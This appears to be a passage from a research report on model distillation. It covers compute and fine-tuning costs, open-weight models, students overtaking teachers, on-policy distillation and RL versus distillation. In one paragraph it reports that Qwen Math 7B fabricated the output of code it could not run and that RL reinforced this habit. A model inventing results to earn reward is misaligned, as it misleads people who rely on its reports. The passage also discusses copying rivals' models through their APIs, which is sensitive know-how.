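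If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do about as well as one with two fifths of it that didn't distill. Even this assumes that the leader gains nothing from distillation, but leading companies routinely distill their own models. They can also keep their best models off the market or sell them only to selected customers, which would leave a distiller with a weaker teacher.

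### Does the distiller need its own base model?

Pretraining a large base model is expensive, but a medium-sized country can afford it. The *A.X K2* model, part of a South Korean government project to develop the country's own AI, has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says its pretraining was planned around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days. That is about 860,000 chip-hours, or $3.4 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, not counting experiments or failed runs.

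A distiller can also avoid this cost by downloading an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks these models by an index that combines many tests, and Chinese companies made the top four. The table shows their scores in November 2026. Thinking Machines, an American company, fine-tunes open models for customers and charges by the token. To estimate the cost of fine-tuning, the last two columns multiply the prices in its *Models & Pricing* by the size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning set and by Lambert's lower estimate, respectively.

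| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens | Fine-tuning on 150 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 | $128,000 | $4.8 million |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 | not offered | not offered |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 | $20,000 | $0.75 million |
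| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 | $58,000 | $2.2 million |

These prices are far above the cost of the computation. GLM-5.3 has only slightly more active parameters than R1, yet fine-tuning it on 150 billion tokens would cost over ten times the earlier estimate. The listed rates are for training on very long texts, which costs more, and they also cover the provider's idle chips and profit. In return, the customer needs no chips. Thinking Machines announced in *Tinker* that it had dropped its waiting list, so a small company can sign up.

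The service is limited, though, because it uses LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. Huynh (2026) says in *Tinker Model Pricing* that LoRA works about as well as full fine-tuning on modest amounts of data but is unsuitable for very large data sets. Huynh works for a competing provider, but the point applies to LoRA in general. A distiller with 150 billion tokens would probably want to train all the weights, which would require renting or owning chips.

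### How good are the downloaded models?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue, but they say nobody did economically valuable work with R1.

A distiller who starts from the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has a strong student with plenty left to learn, because the model comes close to the leaders on some tests and falls far short on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. On HLE-Diamond, it scored 39.4 without tools, while a closed model scored 65.8. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild entire programs, the scores were 31.5 and 65.0.

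A downloaded model also reflects what its developer was willing to release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from part of K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version from before the removal. Anyone who wanted the lost performance would have to restore it themselves.

### Hardware for running and training them

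Running one of these models takes less hardware than its size might suggest. AMD (2026) fitted all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. A service with many users needs far more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the hosting company Northflank. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

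The chips don't have to be American. Huawei supports K3.1 Pro on its Ascend systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), although that support is for running the model, not training it.

Training all the weights requires much more memory. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the writers' company, Applied Compute, did this. A saved copy of the training state takes up 28 terabytes, about 18 times as much as the weights that AMD loaded. The released weights are mostly in a compressed form that uses about half a byte per parameter. Training needs about ten bytes per parameter, because it keeps a more precise copy of each weight and running averages that determine how far to adjust it. Even so, Applied Compute, an outside company, had the training working a month after Moonshot released the weights, and trained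 a programming agent within a day.

LoRA needs less computing power. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour RL run on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. K3's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13 to 23 out of 30. The developers had limited its answers to 4,096 tokens and counted anything longer as wrong, so K3 may mostly have learned to finish within the limit. The run is better evidence that outsiders can do RL on a model this large than that they can make it more intelligent with so little computing power.

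### Who builds on open models

Start-ups already use open models in this way. The programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power and Cursor's own training for the rest. So although the free base let Cursor enter the field, Cursor still used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used to make the base.

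Another programming company, Cognition, may have done something similar. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* quotes a venture capitalist who thought its SWE-1.5 was a customized version of Z.ai's GLM 4.6. The article says that start-ups of this size lack the money to pretrain a model, so they focus on RL and other post-training, where they can use their own customers' data. Other companies simply use the models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, according to Fortune (2026).

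Developers could stop publishing their best weights. Epoch AI observed in April that Meta seemed to be retreating from open models and that Alibaba kept its strongest models closed. Alibaba has since released a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so the supply of open models had not ended by November. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can also keep using it, though it may slowly become outdated.

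### Who can't afford to distill?

Very few actors lack the computing power to distill a particular skill. A start-up or a well-funded university group can fine-tune a strong open model on a few billion tokens for tens of thousands of dollars, and the text may cost about as much or somewhat more. With perhaps ten million dollars, an organization could buy and train on as much text as Moonshot and MiniMax took together, by the low end of Lambert's estimate. It would need engineers who know how to do this, but not its own base model.

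Staying close to the frontier across many skills is much more expensive. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million a year on R&D computing and were still behind. That cost rules out most universities and start-ups, as well as governments that will not pay for a program of that size year after year. A large state could probably afford this, but it might still lack the chips for large-scale RL and for running the finished model for many users, and buying more text from a teacher would not fix that shortage.

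## Can a student model become better than its teacher by copying it?

Few developers lack the computing power to copy a particular skill, but a student trained by copying might still get no better than its teacher. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly gives each answer exactly as often as the teacher does, so it has the same expected score. If *T(y|x)* is the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *r(x,y)* is the score for that answer, then the teacher's expected score on the question is the sum of *T(y|x)* × *r(x,y)* over all answers. A perfect student has the same probabilities and therefore the same sum.

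Copying several teachers instead of one isn't enough to make a student better than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a student which perfectly imitates a mixture of teachers gets the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best teacher's score. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that a student does better than every source of its training data.

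The proof assumes that all the teachers answer the same questions equally often, that nobody sorts their answers, and that the student picks its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can drop any of these assumptions, and a student can then overtake its teacher.

### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose a teacher takes a ten-question multiple-choice test many times. On seven questions, it picks the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. On the other three, it has a misconception, so it picks the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. A student trains on these answers and learns how often the teacher gives each one.

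| | Seven questions with random slips | Three questions with a misconception | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Student that answers in proportion to its probabilities | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Student that always gives its most probable answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last student in effect gives the teacher's most common answer. This removes random slips but keeps misconceptions that the teacher repeats in most attempts, so the student becomes more reliable where the teacher was mostly right and worse where it was mostly wrong. Developers control how strongly a model favors its most probable option with a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks that option.

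Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, leaving out all games by players above a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or the board. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, as expected if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

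A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not overtake those players. The researchers found that stronger players' moves varied less in the positions they could compare, which left less variation to average out. Random mistakes may roughly explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The researchers also caution that their results give no reason to expect a student to find solutions that its human sources could not have devised.

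When the teacher is a single AI model, its owner can also turn down its temperature and get the same 70% as in the example above, so the student has overtaken only the teacher at its usual temperature. Training on the teacher's most common answers is more useful for long problems, because picking the most likely word at every step is not the same as voting on the final answer. A distiller can buy twenty solutions to each problem, keep those that reach the most common answer, and train the student on them. The student may then do in one attempt what the teacher could do only by voting over twenty.

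### Removing wrong answers

A distiller that can check answers doesn't need a vote. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with a known solution, or run tests on code, and the distiller can throw away everything that fails.

Suppose a teacher uses method A half the time and method B the other half. A works on 80% of problems and B on 40%, so the teacher's score is 60%. In 100 attempts, the teacher succeeds 40 times with A and 20 times with B. A student that trains only on the successes therefore learns to use A two thirds of the time, and its score is 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40% ≈ 67%. In general, a method's share of the filtered data is its original share multiplied by its success rate and divided by the overall success rate, so any method that works better than average becomes more common.

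The student in this example learned from the checker's filtering which of the teacher's methods to prefer, but it learned no method that the teacher lacked. Problems that the teacher never solves add nothing to the filtered data, and a checker that looks only at final answers will let through some bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

### Combining several teachers

A distiller can also buy model outputs from more than one company. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a student can gain from having several teachers. They used simulated experts to write paragraphs about a fictional world, fine-tuned GPT-2 on those paragraphs, and then asked it to complete facts about that world.

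In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A student trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right. For each fact, about 20 experts would give the right answer, while the other 80 would give many different wrong ones, so the right answer was easily the most common.

Real sources often share misconceptions, and voting fails when they do. The student can still do well if each teacher writes mostly about topics on which it is accurate. With two teachers, the one that is better on a topic has to supply more of the text on it. Abreu and colleagues varied how often their experts wrote outside their own subjects, and students reached high accuracy when there were enough experts and those experts rarely did so.

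A distiller can arrange this deliberately. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 90, so each averages 75. A student that learned mathematics from the first and programming from the second, and scored five points below its teacher in each, would average 85. It would have the highest average of the three without being the best at either subject. Someone who looks only at an average of many tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that the student had outgrown its teachers.

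Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a student to surpass its teachers, by connecting facts that are spread across them. One teacher might have learned which town an inventor came from, and another which river runs through that town. A student that learned both facts could name the river in the inventor's home town, though neither teacher could.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The clearest early cases of students overtaking their teachers came from research on whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small, weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

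They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose a teacher scores 60% and its student scores 75%, but the student would have scored 90% if trained on correct answers. The student has recovered half the gap. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer.

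*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives two reasons why a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. The student was already the more capable model, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. The teacher may also have some knowledge that the student lacks. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer trying to catch up, because mistakes in the teacher's text need not hold back a more capable student. But it does not show that a student can get frontier abilities from a teacher without them.

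More recent work has recovered much more of the gap on small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning known methods by hand and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. One of the agents' simpler methods, which recovered 75%, kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted the student's own way of grouping the examples. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

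### Twenty-four teachers for one student

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (May 2026), Princeton researchers Lu and Liu tested weak and strong teachers in pretraining. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each teacher then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which trained on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next word in the text, and the researchers tried six ways of weighting the two.

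The table shows average accuracy on 15 tests for some of the teachers. Lu and Liu report the student's gain as a percentage of its score without a teacher. The last column converts that gain into an approximate score.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's relative gain | Student's accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.1% |
| 0.7B, 10 billion tokens | 34.9% | −0.5% | 39.9% |
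| 0.7B, 30 billion tokens | 37.8% | +1.3% | 40.6% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens | 39.9% | +1.5% | 40.7% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 43.2% | +4.3% | 41.8% |
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 42.7% | +4.3% | 41.8% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | 46.6% | +2.8% | 41.2% |

Most of the weaker teachers helped the student, and so did a teacher that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. The strongest teacher helped less than one of the same size that was trained much less thoroughly, another example of the capacity gap.

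The gains are small, since an improvement of 4.3% is less than two points. Choosing the best of six weightings after seeing the scores would also produce some apparent gain by luck alone. By the same rough conversion to points, the student finished above only those teachers that it already matched or beat without their help. The study is good evidence that a weaker model can usefully teach a stronger one, but little evidence that a weak student can overtake a strong teacher.

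### On-policy distillation

The best evidence of that kind comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student does the writing and the teacher's probabilities serve as detailed feedback. One round works like this:

1. The student receives a problem and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have chosen the same token at that point.
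3. For each token, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.
5. The improved student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student gives a careless step a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The difference in log probability is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.3, so training strongly reduces the probability of that step. If the student later writes "check" with a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the difference is +1.1, so training makes the word more likely.

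In on-policy distillation, the student gets feedback on its own mistakes and how to recover from them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only the situations that a good teacher gets into. The student also gets a signal for every token, while RL typically gives one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching RL's results on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute.

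*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports a small-scale experiment in which a student overtook its teacher by copying it. The two were copies of the same model, but only the teacher had trained on a set of school mathematics problems. The student solved 14.4% of the test problems before distillation, and afterwards it surpassed the teacher's 20.5%.

On-policy distillation doesn't always work. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, which a higher test score doesn't guarantee.

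The ceiling argument still applies if training continues until the feedback disappears, because that happens only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. For the student to become better than the teacher and stay better, a developer has to change the feedback or stop training early.

### An 8B student passes a 30B teacher

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, changed the feedback. They found that the difference between teacher and student was on average 3.5 times as large for style and formatting words as for mathematical content. Much of the training in ordinary on-policy distillation therefore goes toward making the student sound like the teacher.

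Their method sizes each adjustment by how much more or less likely the token has become since the student was a base model. The teacher only accepts or rejects the direction of the adjustment, so the student goes further in directions it has already taken, wherever the teacher agrees. This check is essential. When the researchers removed it, a 1.7B student ended up writing answers of 5 to 13 tokens and solved nothing.

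The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 25.02 | 42.87 | 52.64 | 62.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 30B | 25.02 | 43.15 | 53.14 | 73.82 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MiMo 7B | 25.02 | 50.65 | 59.29 | 70.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | 36.07 | 62.79 | 70.55 | 73.82 |
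| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B | 37.03 | 65.74 | 76.11 | 73.82 |

Only the 8B student passed its teacher, scoring 76.11% against 73.82%, and only with the new method. The teacher's size advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the teacher is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token.

Some of the students' gain may have come from abilities they already had. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, but Fang and colleagues trained and tested them with this mode off. In one run with a 1.7B student, the average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to around 6,000 within 20 rounds. The training may have partly restored a habit of long reasoning that Qwen3's developers had already taught the model. Fang and colleagues did not compare the finished students with the original models in long-reasoning mode, which would have helped settle this.

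*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar result, though closer to a tie. The method gave more weight to the teacher's advice where following it seemed likely to lead to correct final answers. The 1.7B student averaged 35.0 in mathematics, against 34.1 for its 4B teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored almost ten points lower.

### Students that overtake and fall back

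*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even ordinary on-policy distillation can temporarily take a student past its teacher. The students were agents that did household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, all simulated in text. A Qwen student with 2 billion parameters learned from a 27B teacher, and a small Gemma model, E4B, learned from a 31B teacher. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

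| Student and tasks | Before | Teacher | Student's best point | End of training | End, with good choices protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, shopping | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, science | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, household | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, shopping | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
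| Gemma, science | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

In five of the six cases, the student passed its teacher and then lost much or all of its lead. Zhong and colleagues call this overshoot and explain it with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it completes 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of tasks. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it completes about 10% of tasks. Distillation pulls both numbers toward 83%. If the weaker decision improves before the stronger one gets much worse, the student briefly completes almost 0.99 × 0.83 = 82% of tasks. With more training, the stronger decision also falls to 83%, and the student ends at the teacher's level of 69%.

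The same thing happened in the real runs. In one household task, heating an apple, the Qwen student almost never went to the microwave at first, but after 15 updates it did so with a probability of 0.87. Over the same period, its probability of then choosing the correct action, "heat apple", fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076. The student now completed the task, but further training would keep making it less likely to choose that correct action.

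In this model, a student that is worse than its teacher at every decision cannot surpass it. The student needs some strength of its own to combine with the teacher's corrections. The real students evidently had such strengths or developed them during training, since at their best they completed 57% of the household tasks that their teachers usually failed.

Stopping training at the best moment is difficult because performance peaks at different times on different kinds of task. Zhong and colleagues instead switched off the teacher's feedback on any choice that was part of a successful attempt and that the teacher rated lower than the student did. They also stepped in when the probability of such a choice fell below one half. With these changes, the student beat its teacher in every case, as the last column of the table shows, though by only 0.6 points for Gemma in science. The method requires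 information about which attempts succeeded, so the student no longer learns from the teacher alone, and the training is partway to RL.

### Which of these methods can a customer use?

A company that buys text from a rival can use some of these methods but not the ones behind the autumn 2026 results.

| Method | What the distiller needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Averaging out random mistakes | Text, ideally several answers to each question |
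| Removing wrong answers | Text, plus a separate way to check it |
| Combining teachers | Text from each teacher |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels or answers |
| Lu and Liu's pretraining | Probabilities for every possible next token |
| On-policy distillation, including the methods of Fang, Wang and Zhong | Probabilities for text that the student wrote |

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest teachers for web agents usually don't reveal their probabilities or use the same tokens as the student. A developer can therefore use methods that need probabilities if it distills its own models, downloads an open-weight teacher or has stolen one.

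Researchers are looking for substitutes for the teacher's probabilities that need only text. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's answer and writes a diagnosis and corrections. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student consults a stronger model during a task, and the developer keeps the attempts that succeed. The student then tries the same tasks again without help. The developer gets token-by-token feedback by having the student score its new attempt twice, with and without a successful example in view, so the student's own probabilities replace the teacher's. A company with access to a rival's API could do this, although each piece of advice would require another request.

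### Sonnet and Opus

Lambert gives an example of a student passing its teacher among much larger models. He says Claude Sonnet (he thinks version 3.5) overtook Claude Opus with the help of Anthropic's internal distillation. In Interconnects, he compares saying that Chinese models could never pass the American frontier through distillation to saying that Sonnet could never beat Opus. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the frontier this way, and says the outcome depends heavily on when each company releases its models.

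The comparison is evidence against a strict ceiling, but it is little evidence of how often a rival could do the same. Sonnet 3.5 came out about three months after the Opus model it outperformed, so Anthropic also had time to improve its data and methods. Lambert does not separate the effects of these improvements from those of distillation. Unlike a customer in another country, Anthropic also had Opus's weights and could generate as much text as it wanted, including from versions it never released.

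### Would it work on a frontier teacher?

In the experiments where a student overtook a stronger teacher, the student had at most 8 billion parameters and the teacher had at most about 30 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. GPT-4 was a far larger student, but its teacher was much weaker, and the tasks were mostly choices between two labels. The one attempt to apply a successful method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, achieved almost nothing.

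The tests were also narrow. Fang and colleagues trained their student models on mathematics and then tested them on mathematics, while Zhong and colleagues tested their agents on the kinds of tasks they had practiced. The teachers were general-purpose models, used as released. Beating such a teacher at one practiced skill is much easier than beating it at every skill. Neither group checked whether its students had become worse at anything else.

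The failed chess model suggests that gains may shrink as teachers improve, since a better teacher makes fewer random mistakes for its students to average out. This probably matters least for long programming tasks, because even the best models still fail many of them and a distiller can often run tests to find out which attempts worked.

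## What does reinforcement learning add after distillation?

A student that keeps copying its teacher ends up at the teacher's level, so researchers who got students past their teachers had to change the feedback or stop training early. Reinforcement learning scores each attempt on whether it solves the task, so it does not pull the student toward the teacher's level.

DeepSeek's method, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is a common way to do this. The model attempts a question 16 times, and a checker gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then calculates how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

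advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

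This formula doesn't include the teacher's ability, so a student that learned from a teacher with a 60% success rate can improve beyond 60%, as long as some of its attempts at a question succeed and others fail. Once all 16 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the developer needs harder questions.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

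pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a test is the average of its pass@k on each problem. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, a model has a 30% chance of solving each of six problems in one attempt, and a 2% chance of solving each of the other four. After RL, it has a 90% chance on each of the six and no chance on the other four.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
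| Before RL | 19% | 66% | 95% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% | 60% |

RL has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve four of the problems, however often it tries. Researchers use pass@k at large k as a rough measure of everything a model can solve, often called its reasoning boundary. A high pass@100 is not much use to someone who can't tell which of the 100 answers is right. But it matters a lot for RL, because the checker can identify rare correct answers and training can then make them common.

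### RL against distillation

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation and RL by training eight base models separately with each method on the same mathematics questions. For distillation, the teacher wrote one answer to each question. The teacher was a 14B Qwen model that had already been through RL, except that the smallest student had a 1.5B teacher. The researchers also tried distillation followed by RL, but only on models of up to 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

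| Base model | Before | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

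RL alone beat distillation alone for seven of the eight models, and distillation followed by RL did best wherever it was tried. For the three smallest Qwen models, distilling first added only 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone, which could easily be chance. It added more than 6 points for Gemma 2B and Llama 3B, which started out weakest at mathematics.

The exception, Qwen Math 7B, tended to write Python code to solve a problem and then make up the output, since it had no way to run the code. The made-up output was often right, so RL reinforced the habit. The teacher never answered this way, so distillation removed the habit.

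Javaheri and colleagues tried several ways to improve distillation, including giving the teacher eight attempts at each question and keeping one correct answer. This gained about a point at best, and none of the changes put distillation ahead of RL.

The group also calculated pass@k for k up to 128, drawing 256 answers to each question from three of the students. RL was ahead at k = 1, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation followed by RL had the best accuracy and sometimes higher pass@k too. According to a related study, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a distilled model's score over many attempts indicates how good later RL could make it.

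A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can combine feedback from distillation and RL. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that on-policy distillation improved students quickly and then stalled, while RL improved them more slowly but for longer. When they added the two training signals, performance declined late in training. They got better results by using the teacher's preferences only on successful attempts, to decide which tokens got the most credit. With this method, a Qwen3 4B student's average score rose from 46.3 to 59.0, compared with 56.0 for on-policy distillation.

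### Covering and seeking modes

Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference in pass@k by calling distillation "mode-covering" and RL "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, here a way of answering that a model often uses.

Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, always correctly. A student uses algebra 99% of the time and geometry 1%. Each time the teacher uses a method, distillation penalizes the student by −log *q*, where *q* is the student's probability of using that method. The average penalty is 2.31 for this student, and would be 0.69 for one that used each method half the time. As the student's probability of using geometry approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Distillation therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, including methods that a small student may carry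 out badly.

Under RL, a student that almost always uses algebra gets the same reward as one that uses algebra and geometry equally, as long as it gets the answers right. The reward therefore doesn't encourage it to keep using geometry. It also tries algebra far more often, so algebra receives most of the reinforcement. The student becomes reliable at algebra but may fail on problems that only geometry can solve.

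The group gives a mathematical argument for this account but calls its application to pass@k speculative. RL that also rewards varied answers would keep more of the alternatives.

### Why DeepSeek found the opposite

DeepSeek compared distillation with RL alone on a 32B Qwen base model, and distillation did better on AIME and other benchmarks. The RL-only model was trained for more than 10,000 steps.

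| Test | RL alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 was a much better teacher than the 14B Qwen model, and it had acquired its ability through RL on a far larger base model. DeepSeek's comparison therefore shows that a small model improves more when distilled from a large RL-trained model than when trained with RL itself.

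Javaheri and colleagues tested the same 32B student of R1 and got a different result. The student averaged 91.4% on their three tests. A Qwen 32B model trained with DAPO, a strong RL recipe, scored 93.6%, and one trained with a weaker recipe on easier questions scored 85.1%. Their tests were easier than AIME and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768. The short limit probably hurt a student trained to reason at length. Whether distillation or RL scores higher evidently depends on the teacher, the RL recipe and the token limit.

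DeepSeek thought that RL could improve its distilled students substantially, and their scores left room for it to help. Even the 7B student reached 83.3% on AIME when DeepSeek took the most common of its 64 answers to each problem, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. The student could therefore already produce right answers to more of the problems than R1 typically solved in one try, though it wasn't necessarily better than R1, which didn't get 64 attempts. RL could make those right answers more frequent.

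### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not extend what it can solve. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The RL-trained versions did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

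Lucky guesses could explain such a result in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions in a school mathematics test. The model solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound line of reasoning. On the only two problems they checked, they also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by its RL-trained version.

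A 7B model distilled from R1, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods cannot. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that RL models lost the ability to solve more questions than they newly learned to solve, even as their accuracy on one attempt improved.

Several later experiments suggest that RL can sometimes extend what a model can solve. If it never did, a distiller would need a teacher for every new ability.

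Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k can fall even when a model makes real gains. A model that solves a question in one of eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. More training on that question can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the model's answers. When they tracked individual problems through RL, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Much of the decline came from training for too long. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training questions, pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

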